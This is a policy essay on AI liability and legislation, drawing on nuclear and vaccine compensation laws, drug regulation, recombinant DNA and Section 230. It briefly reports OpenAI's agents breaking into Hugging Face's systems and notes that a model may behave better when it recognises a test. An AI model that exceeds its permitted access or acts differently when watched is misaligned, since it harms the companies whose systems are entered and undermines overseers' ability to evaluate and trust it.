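A few memorable debates are weak evidence of what most legislators discuss. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a Google model to identify the speeches about AI and work and classify their arguments. A person also read 538 speeches, and the model's judgment of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the person's 97.8% of the time. This check makes the study more trustworthy than the January survey of Congress.

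The share of speeches that mentioned AI or automation rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. When speakers proposed responses to AI's effects on work, 55.2% of the proposals were about investing in AI or encouraging its use, and 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it. Only 2.3% concerned compensation, which here means income support for workers, not lawsuits against developers. Radical-left parties were the most likely to call for restrictions, and governing parties were more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties.

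The study didn't measure attention to catastrophic risk, but a rough ceiling is the 1.70% of speeches in 2026 that were about AI, which also covered jobs, deepfakes, hospitals and weapons. About a third of those AI speeches concerned work, up from 18% in 2023. Speeches about AI and work therefore roughly tripled, from 0.19% to 0.57% of all speeches, and made up about 60% of the increase in attention to AI. AI speeches on other subjects grew from about 0.87% to 1.13%. Catastrophic risk may have received more attention within that group, but we can't tell from the published totals.

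The study covers lower houses and single-chamber parliaments, so it excludes the Lords debates and the European Parliament. It also ends three months before the Hugging Face breach.

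## Nuclear power and vaccines: when Congress limited lawsuits

In 1957, Congress capped what nuclear power companies would owe after an accident, and in 1986 it moved most vaccine injury claims out of the ordinary courts. In both cases, the industry feared it couldn't afford the lawsuits. Both laws are still in force, and several scholars and insurers want to copy the nuclear one for AI.

### The nuclear ceiling

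Congress first let private companies own reactors in 1954, but few wanted to. A bad accident could bankrupt a utility, and insurers together would cover only $60 million. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The available insurance would have covered less than 1% of that damage.

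Industry spokesmen told Congress that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but that companies would have to give up nuclear power unless Congress limited their liability. The two statements are consistent, because one loss of that size would ruin a company, and the people who knew the reactors best were unwilling to take that risk.

The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, capped liability at $560 million per accident. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), this combined the $60 million insurers would provide with $500 million from the government. The cap was 8% of the government's damage estimate, and the companies would owe nothing beyond the cap.

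In 1975 Congress began shifting the government's share to the industry by requiring every owner of a large reactor to help pay for an accident at any of these reactors. By November 1982 there were 80 of them, enough for private money to exceed the original $560 million, which effectively ended the federal guarantee for large reactors.

NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures for 2025. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and the owners of 95 reactors share any further damage up to a limit. After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million per reactor. The most owners can be charged is about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge, which brings the total available to a little over $16 billion. By comparison, the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than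 $200 billion in damage. Congress has promised to consider further relief if the money runs out, but a future Congress could decide against it.

### The 1978 ruling and Three Mile Island

People living near two planned power plants in the Carolinas challenged the liability ceiling in court. A federal trial judge ruled it unconstitutional and also thought it would encourage carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978, in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It held that a guaranteed fund, together with Congress's promise of further help, was a fair substitute for the right to sue a utility that might be bankrupt. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered the concern about carelessness by arguing that an accident would also devastate the utility's own finances.

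Nine months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had money ready for pregnant women and families with young children by the time the governor advised them to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses and asked people to return what they didn't spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

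The last lawsuit did not end until 2003. Insurers paid $71 million in total, $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The fund thus made small emergency payments quickly, but resolving disputed claims was slow and expensive. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, and the total was far below the ceiling, so the case did not show how the system would handle a catastrophe.

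Three Mile Island did support Burger's argument about carelessness. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers paid for claims and litigation. Utilities therefore had a strong reason to avoid accidents even though their liability to neighbors was limited. AI developers have less reason to avoid them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's data centers kept running, and the company released a new flagship model six weeks after admitting responsibility.

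### Whether the ceiling is a subsidy

Critics call the ceiling a hidden subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. If each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident on the scale of Fukushima, the $184 billion of damage above the ceiling comes to an expected $1.84 million per reactor per year. That is more than the $1.1 million average premium for a site with one reactor. If the chance is one in a million, the subsidy is only $184,000.

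The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has replied that the Act provides its protection "at no cost to the public or the government", according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted* (2013). Arceneaux and colleagues also describe the cost to the public as negligible. Both claims are based only on what the government has spent so far. The industry still saves money on insurance it doesn't have to buy, just as a homeowner excused from buying fire insurance saves money even if the house never burns down.

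Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives a better defense of limiting liability. No company can pay more than it owns, so a liability cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, can leave victims with more money than unlimited liability would. That is probably true of a small utility. But if a company is rich enough to pay more than the cap, victims bear the losses above the cap that it could have covered.

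### Vaccines

In the early 1980s many parents came to believe that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had given their children brain damage, a link that later research mostly failed to confirm. Justice Antonin Scalia later wrote in a Supreme Court opinion that the vaccine's manufacturers faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales, and production problems at Lederle led to shortages in 1984.

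Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains, an injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and officials called special masters decide it. The petitioner does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If the injury appears on an official table and meets its conditions, such as starting within a set time after the shot, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. A petitioner can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, although the Act limits what such a suit can claim.

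A tax on vaccines funds the awards. PolicyRisk (2026) puts it at 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine protects against. Awards for medical costs and lost earnings have no fixed limit, but those for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, and the family of someone who dies receives $250,000. Congress has never raised these amounts for inflation. Each would need to be about $750,000 today to match its 1986 value.

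In 2011 the Supreme Court greatly strengthened the manufacturers' protection. Hannah Bruesewitz had developed seizures as a baby after a vaccination, and her parents argued that the manufacturer, Wyeth, should have sold a safer design. The court ruled 6 to 2 that the Act bars all claims over a vaccine's design. People can still sue over a contaminated batch or a missing warning. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that nobody would now make manufacturers improve their designs as science advanced. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, answered that Congress had left design to federal regulators. That argument would be much weaker for AI, because most victims would complain about a system's design and no federal agency approves those designs.

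### How well the vaccine fund has worked

Between 1988 and August 2026, people filed 30,096 petitions, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that runs the program. Of those decided, 13,310 won compensation and 13,360 did not. The losing petitions include thousands that blamed vaccines for autism, which the special masters rejected. Later petitions succeeded more often, with 74% of decided petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 winning compensation. Congress created the program for children, but it now mostly pays adults, and three-quarters of the winners from that later period had received a flu shot.

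HRSA puts total compensation at about $5.6 billion, but its yearly figures show that roughly $650 million of this paid legal fees and costs. It also states that about one person was compensated for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its table lists 11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses, which is nearly two per million. Both rates are very low, and about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury.

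The vaccine compensation program's main failure is that it decides petitions too slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) discusses a 240-day deadline for these decisions, but they take two to three years on average.

A no-fault fund can also compensate a much smaller share of claims than this one does. A separate federal program covers vaccines and treatments used in emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the program had received 14,760 claims by June 2026 and compensated 90. It had found fewer than 2% of decided claims eligible. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, but victims who lose the right to sue depend heavily on how a fund handles their claims.

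Compensation funds also depend on politics. In October 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine skeptic who runs the health department, launched a plan that would pay doctors for reporting suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). As secretary, he can also propose changes to the table of injuries. An AI fund run by a cabinet department could go from generous to useless when a new president takes office.

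### Could AI developers share the bill?

Scholars have mostly looked to the nuclear law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the causes and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a system similar to Price-Anderson. Trout would make developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for AI catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, and would require them to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue.

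A July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI, outlines a more detailed plan. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes the plan as roughly $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private AI auditors, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends licensing such auditors.

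The nuclear pool works partly because it includes 95 reactors. Probably only about five companies would count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. To fill a $20 billion pool, each would have to promise $4 billion. The richest could probably find the money, but a disaster that made customers and investors abandon AI would hurt all five just when they had to pay.

Sharing the cost also weakens each company's reason to be careful. Suppose one developer causes $10.5 billion in damage. Insurance pays $500 million and the five companies split the rest equally, so the careless one pays $2 billion and its four rivals pay a total of $8 billion. Congress could reduce this problem by charging the company at fault a larger share.

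The rivals would at least have a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and two top executives lost their jobs. But AI developers compete for the same customers, which utilities seldom did, and letting a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model would give away valuable secrets. An insurer with its own technical staff could inspect the models instead.

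Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favors requiring each AI developer to carry at least about $2 billion of cover through an insurer that the developers own jointly. He would forbid them to use their own insurance subsidiaries, because Google could otherwise meet the requirement by insuring itself. Trout works for AIUC, which could profit from a bigger market for AI insurance, but it did not fund this research.

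Copying the vaccine fund would be riskier. Vaccine makers pay the same tax per dose no matter how many injuries their product causes, so the tax gives them no reason to make it safer. Trout thinks funds of this type are reasonable only alongside strict regulation, which vaccines have and AI mostly doesn't. But a tax-funded program could compensate a company if an AI agent wrecked its server, even if nobody knew whose agent it was.

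### Can anyone price the risk?

Insurers never had many nuclear accidents to study either. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes the liability policies, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and charges more for those they rate less safe. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backward from premiums and found that insurers were assuming one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Later experience was much closer to the insurers' figure.

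The finding is encouraging, but the study came out two years after Three Mile Island, so insurers may already have learned from the accident. Insurers also charge extra when they are unsure, which would have made their estimate look pessimistic whatever they knew. And they were pricing policies with firm limits on payouts, not the full cost of a catastrophe.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that AI risk is in one way easier to price than nuclear risk, because insurers can attack a working model to see how it fails, which nobody would do to a working reactor. But a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and Trout acknowledges that models change much faster than reactors. He thinks even crude premiums could help if they rose with the amount of AI a company ran.

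Insurers are cautious about AI for now. Trout's conversations with them suggest that they would charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe insurance, and that few would cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of coverage would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, while a nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of coverage. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of coverage. According to CSIS, state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

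The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is growing. They may be right about chatbot mistakes and small breaches. But the specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, so they are weak evidence that anyone will insure a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. That would bring in more capital, but the buyers would still have to guess the odds.

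They would also need to agree on what counts as a disaster. Instruments can measure a radiation leak, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what qualifies as an "AI incident". If a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a bank's systems and they fail, lawyers could argue for years about whether the criminal or the agent caused the loss. The drugmaker Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over a 2017 cyberattack, largely about whether it was an act of war.

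### What Congress got in return

Congress limited lawsuits against companies that were leaving a business or refusing to enter it. AI developers are spending enormous sums to get ahead of each other, so Congress doesn't need to cap their liability to keep them working. The argument for a cap is stronger for hospitals and small firms that might avoid useful AI because they can't insure it, but a law could help them without limiting developers' liability.

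Both times, Congress also secured protections for the public. Reactor owners had to carry insurance and later to pay for each other's accidents, and they already needed a federal license. Vaccine makers already needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Rizek (2025) notes in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* that the 1986 Act added a national system for reporting side effects and rules on informed consent. The RISE Act, which would give some AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure, would require much less. If Congress limits AI liability, a fair bargain would include compulsory insurance, reports of every serious incident, and a regulator able to stop a dangerous model.

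CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI but delay it until there is better data on incidents. Waiting is wise because such protection is hard to remove. Congress first passed the Price-Anderson Act for ten years, after which insurers were expected to have a safety record to work from. It has since extended the Act repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2065.

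## Drugs, recombinant DNA and the internet: a law after deaths, no law, and early immunity

Congress did not require drug companies to show that new medicines were safe until after an untested one killed more than 100 people in 1937. In the 1970s, biologists warned that their own research might start an epidemic, and Congress considered a dozen bills on the subject but passed none. In 1996, before most Americans were online, Congress protected websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. Senators from both parties now call that protection a mistake.

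### The elixir and the 1938 drug law

By the 1930s the federal food and drug law of 1906 was obviously out of date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put together an exhibit of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter called the American Chamber of Horrors. But the bill to replace the old law stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that people had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its safety, and that the law didn't require safety tests. The company then shipped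 240 gallons of the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Once the deaths began, the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the elixir. They and local officials recovered all but about six gallons, which killed 107 people by the FDA's count, many of them children with sore throats.

The FDA could seize the drug only because of its name. "Elixir" implied the product contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the agency could charge misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have broken no federal law. California's attorney general has a similar problem today, since he is suing OpenAI mainly under old laws.

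President Roosevelt signed the new drug law on June 25, 1938, about eight months after doctors first reported the deaths. Because of the disaster, Congress had added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, though a company could sell the drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days.

Earlier deaths had not led to a law. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out at the time that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years. But the elixir killed more than 100 people within weeks, and investigators could trace every death to one company and one ingredient. Congress also had a bill ready and had already settled most of its disagreements over it.

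### Thalidomide and the hearings on drug prices

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the drug industry. Americans were already worried about drug prices, and Wilkening (2019) notes in *The price of pills* that the Federal Trade Commission had published a study of the antibiotics business the year before. According to the FDA's historian John Swann, Kefauver thought patients were paying too much and were misled by extravagant advertising.

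Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. An American company had applied to sell it as Kevadon, but FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved it. About 20,000 Americans took it anyway in a loosely supervised trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

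The law that followed, which President Kennedy signed in October 1962, is best known for requiring companies to prove that a drug works. This addressed Kefauver's complaint about advertising, but it would not have protected anyone from thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The 1938 safety rule had already kept thalidomide off the American market. Other parts of the 1962 law were more relevant to the disaster, because they ended automatic approval after 60 days and tightened the rules on drug trials. The law left out most of Kefauver's proposals on prices.

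The mismatch did little harm because the effectiveness rule was a good one. A similar mismatch might do more harm with AI. Congress might respond to a disaster during a company's internal test by passing the AI LEAD Act, which might not cover an agent that nobody had sold.

### The biologists' pause

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms and often inserts them into bacteria, which copy them. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. Mertz dropped the experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

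In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria types of drug resistance they didn't already have, or combine bacterial DNA with genes from animal viruses. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments they suspected were more dangerous. For some experiments, they wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

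The biologists stopped their own experiments before asking anyone else to act, so they gave up more than the AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter and kept working while they asked governments to act.

The organizers of Asilomar kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the scientists had been "making public policy" and doing so in private. His bill to create a commission on such questions passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017).

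In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar rules into detailed guidelines. They bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies soon adopted them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that most companies chose to comply.

### Cambridge and the bills of 1977

Local politicians were less willing to leave the matter to NIH. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to stop the research at Harvard, warning that something "such as a Frankenstein" could crawl out of the laboratory. Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend their riskier experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The citizens'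 board is good evidence that people without scientific training can reach a moderate decision about a frightening technology if they have time to study it.

Several other towns passed their own rules, as did Maryland and New York. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977), there was by then nearly a consensus that a federal law would come, and the open questions were how broad and how strict it would be.

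Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill in April 1977 and then rewrote it. His version would have created an 11-member commission to license and inspect laboratories. Six members had to be people who had never worked in biological research. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* adds that violators could have been fined up to $10,000 a day.

Representative Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, offered a milder bill in the House. It left the rules to the health secretary and let local committees do most of the inspections. Rogers also wanted federal rules to override local ones, while Kennedy wanted to let cities set stricter rules. Trahan and the AI industry are now having a similar argument about state laws.

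### Why neither bill passed

Scientists lobbied hard, especially against Kennedy's commission. In the summer of 1977, Sullivan reported in the New York Times article *Legislating the Laboratories* that 277 participants at two research conferences had signed protests. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, helped more than two dozen scientific groups agree on what a law should contain. The groups did not oppose all legislation. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that Halvorson thought the House version met most of their principles.

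Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override Cambridge's rules. The chairman of the House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Another article in the student newspaper, *Playing to Win*, quotes a congressional aide who called the university's lobbying "extraordinarily aggressive".

The scientists also had new evidence. In June 1977 about 50 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not make K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, cause an epidemic. Tests on human volunteers supported this conclusion. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the 1974 letter, now mocked people who imagined laboratories full of "monsters and super bugs".

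The scientists' finding that their own research was safe has held up, although they had an obvious interest in reaching it. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that three decades of this research produced no new epidemic germ by accident. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, conceded that the original guidelines had suffered from a lack of advice from infection experts. Senators had worried because leading biologists told them to, and many of those biologists had since changed their minds.

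No accident occurred to revive the bills, but researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, did break the rules early in 1977. They copied a rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the results after discovering the violation, and eventually destroyed them. The story came out that year, while both bills were pending, but nobody had been hurt and neither bill passed.

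Congress could also wait because the NIH guidelines already covered most of the research. By early 1978 House staff wanted only a two-year law extending the guidelines to private laboratories. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, presented this as a way out of a "legislative morass". Rogers's revised bill cleared its committees, as Kennedy's had, but neither got a floor vote. In 1980 a senator proposed only requiring private laboratories to tell the government what they were doing, and Congress did not act on that either.

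Spivak and colleagues suggest that the technology's promise may have outweighed the worries, and give the example of human insulin made by bacteria. But the insulin probably explains little about why the bills failed, because Genentech didn't announce it until September 1978, after the bills had stalled.

The guidelines were hard to revise. Fredrickson admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH forgot to include a procedure for changing them. They stayed practically the same for two and a half years, while scientists learned that many of the restrictions were unnecessary. LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most. That delay was modest for protection against an epidemic, but a statute might have been even harder to revise.

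### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In the 1970s the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research, so scientists who ignored the guidelines risked their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorized genetic treatment on two patients. NIH penalized him on his existing grants and for three years made it harder for him to get new ones. AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so the government can't enforce voluntary guidelines by threatening to withhold grants.

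Recombinant DNA also involved far less money than AI does. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after the letter calling for a pause. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, cofounded Genentech in 1976, which soon raised $100,000 from investors. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a very large developer is 100,000 times that amount.

Even those small stakes gave scientists a reason to neglect the rules or work around them. An observer who spent months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to copy the insulin gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by synthesizing its insulin gene instead of taking it from human cells. AI developers could similarly design their training to stay below a threshold for computing power.

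AI also develops too fast for the approach that worked in the 1970s. The NIH guidelines came almost two years after the biologists' letter, but the riskiest experiments were on hold for much of that time. AI developers have not agreed to a similar pause, so rules that took two years to write would probably arrive after several new generations of models.

People are also harder to reassure about AI. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used *E. coli* K-12, so most of the worry went away once experts had shown that this strain was harmless. A test showing that one AI model is safe is much weaker evidence about the next model, which may have new abilities. By 1977 biologists had good reasons to withdraw their warning, whereas AI researchers learned during 2026 that agents do break into other companies' computers.

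### The ruling behind Section 230

Two early lawsuits gave internet companies a strange incentive not to review what users posted. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a defamatory column on one of its forums. CompuServe hadn't reviewed the column before it appeared, according to EFF, a civil liberties group. In 1995 a New York trial court reached the opposite result in a suit against Prodigy, a rival service. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had sued after an anonymous user accused it of fraud on one of Prodigy's message boards.

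Prodigy used screening software and volunteer board leaders to remove offensive messages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, the court decided that this control made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for what its users wrote. A company could therefore avoid liability by ignoring its forums, and take on liability by trying to clean them up. (Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

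Congress responded within a year with Section 230, which became law in early 1996. It says that a website can't be treated as the publisher of information someone else provides. If a user falsely writes that a restaurant poisons its customers, the restaurant can sue the user but generally not the site. A site also can't be held liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* notes that none of this covers content a company develops itself.

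### Why senators call it a mistake

Members of Congress repeatedly compared AI to social media at the 2023 hearings, and Section 230 was a large part of what they had in mind. In December 2025, five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced a bill to repeal it (Office of Senator Lindsey Graham, *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online*, 2025). They included Hawley, Blumenthal, Durbin and Blackburn, who have all proposed tougher rules for AI.

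Critics mainly complain that Congress wrote the law for simple message boards, and it now protects companies that use algorithms to choose what billions of people see. The companies also gave up almost nothing in return for immunity. Nuclear operators had to buy insurance and vaccine makers needed federal approval, but a website gets immunity whether or not it protects children.

Graham overstates the platforms' protection when he calls them immune from lawsuits. In 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties after finding that it had endangered children, Medill reports. A California jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms to be addictive to young users, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley, New Mexico Attorney General Demand Action to Protect Children Online*. Those cases concerned the companies' own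 conduct, which is one way plaintiffs can avoid Section 230, but suits over product design have had mixed results.

Section 230 probably doesn't protect AI developers much, because a chatbot's maker helps produce its answers and an agent that breaks into a server isn't publishing anything. The senators' lesson is more useful as a warning against new immunities, such as the one in Lummis's RISE Act. Her bill would at least require disclosure in exchange, but if it turned out badly, Congress might take decades to fix it. Section 230 is 30 years old, and the repeal bill had not reached the Senate floor when Medill reported on it in 2026.

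### The case for Section 230

Section 230's defenders argue that it lets people criticize the powerful online. Chris Cox, a California Republican who cowrote the law, makes this case in a 2022 retrospective for the Center for Growth and Opportunity. He notes that the American Civil Liberties Union opposes changing the law because it lets platforms host controversial speech without constant fear of lawsuits. Others defend it because it lets platforms remove harmful posts without becoming liable for the rest.

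Suppose a website carries a million posts a day and ten of them draw threats to sue. If fighting each threat costs $20,000, the site would spend $200,000 a day on lawyers. Deleting the posts would cost almost nothing, so the site would delete them, including the true ones. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar warning from experts that without Section 230, platforms would either censor too much or stop moderating. The First Amendment would still block some suits, but Brannon and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the amendment probably protects less than the statute does.

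This is a strong argument against simply repealing Section 230, but a weak one for giving AI developers similar protection. The restaurant can still sue the person who lied about it. If an AI agent wrecks a company's server without anyone telling it to, the company can sue only the businesses that built and ran the agent. A website that merely hosts other people's AI models, such as Hugging Face, has a better claim to protection, because it can't inspect every model and, without protection, might remove useful ones.

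## When incidents and warnings lead to laws

Congress dealt with the Prodigy ruling in less than a year but never passed a law on recombinant DNA, so the size of a danger can't fully explain when legislators act. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly hold that new regulation follows tragedies. On that view, a disaster angers the public and politicians respond with rules, which fits the 1938 drug law. The main rival theory is regulatory capture, which fits the nuclear liability cap.

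### Focusing events and policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described lawmaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposed solutions, and politics, which includes the balance of parties and the public mood. When the streams meet, supporters of a proposal have a short time to get it passed, which Kingdon called a policy window. He used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the agenda.

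Thomas Birkland later made the idea easier to test by defining a "potential focusing event." As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, such an event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland added "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will get.

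The Hugging Face breach fits this definition fairly well, but recursive self-improvement might not. Unless it causes a disaster, people will probably learn about it gradually, from figures such as the share of research that AI leads. Political scientists call such figures indicators, and epidemics usually reach the agenda through them. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. They found that COVID-19 had an enormous effect on attention but had not yet produced robust lessons for similar hazards. They also note that indicators that rise fast enough can have much the same effect as a sudden disaster.

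### Most disasters change little

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda. Changing policy is harder. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 85 countries whose governments had scored their own disaster preparations from 1 to 5. Between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, scores did not improve more in countries that had unusually frequent or severe disasters in the earlier period. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. For example, disaster deaths were almost three times the long-term national average in Australia and less than half of it in Canada, yet neither country's score changed much.

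The governments scored themselves, which is a serious weakness, because a government whose flood warnings have just failed may give itself a lower score even while it is fixing them. The scores also cover many kinds of preparation, not just new laws. But the study includes disasters that led to no change, which histories of famous laws leave out.

Mass shootings show how attention can fail to produce a federal law. Poliquin, a researcher at UCLA, and his coauthors collected more than 20,000 state firearm bills and nearly 3,200 state laws from 1990 to 2014. They found that state legislatures considered 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting, and some of the laws they collected loosened restrictions. Congress has usually passed no gun law after a mass shooting, but it passed a modest one in 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. DeLeo and colleagues explain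 that on bitterly disputed issues, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. Both sides in the argument over access to powerful models used Mythos in much the same way.

### Research on AI incidents

Few researchers have tested whether AI incidents lead to laws. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) credits high-profile incidents with contributing to some early rules, including a California law that requires bots to identify themselves, but it gives these as examples without testing the claim.

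In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, Lupo (2023) compared three public databases of AI incidents with the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The incidents and the draft's rules matched only loosely. Self-driving vehicles made up almost 9% of incidents in one database but weren't on the draft's list of high-risk uses. The justice system accounted for under 6% of the government incidents in another, yet the draft regulated judicial AI strictly. Lupo concludes that the analysis confirms a link between incidents and regulation, but admits that it can't show how far incidents in government influenced the Commission. The caveat is more convincing than the conclusion, because the databases depend on news coverage and even a perfect match wouldn't show that the incidents caused the rules.

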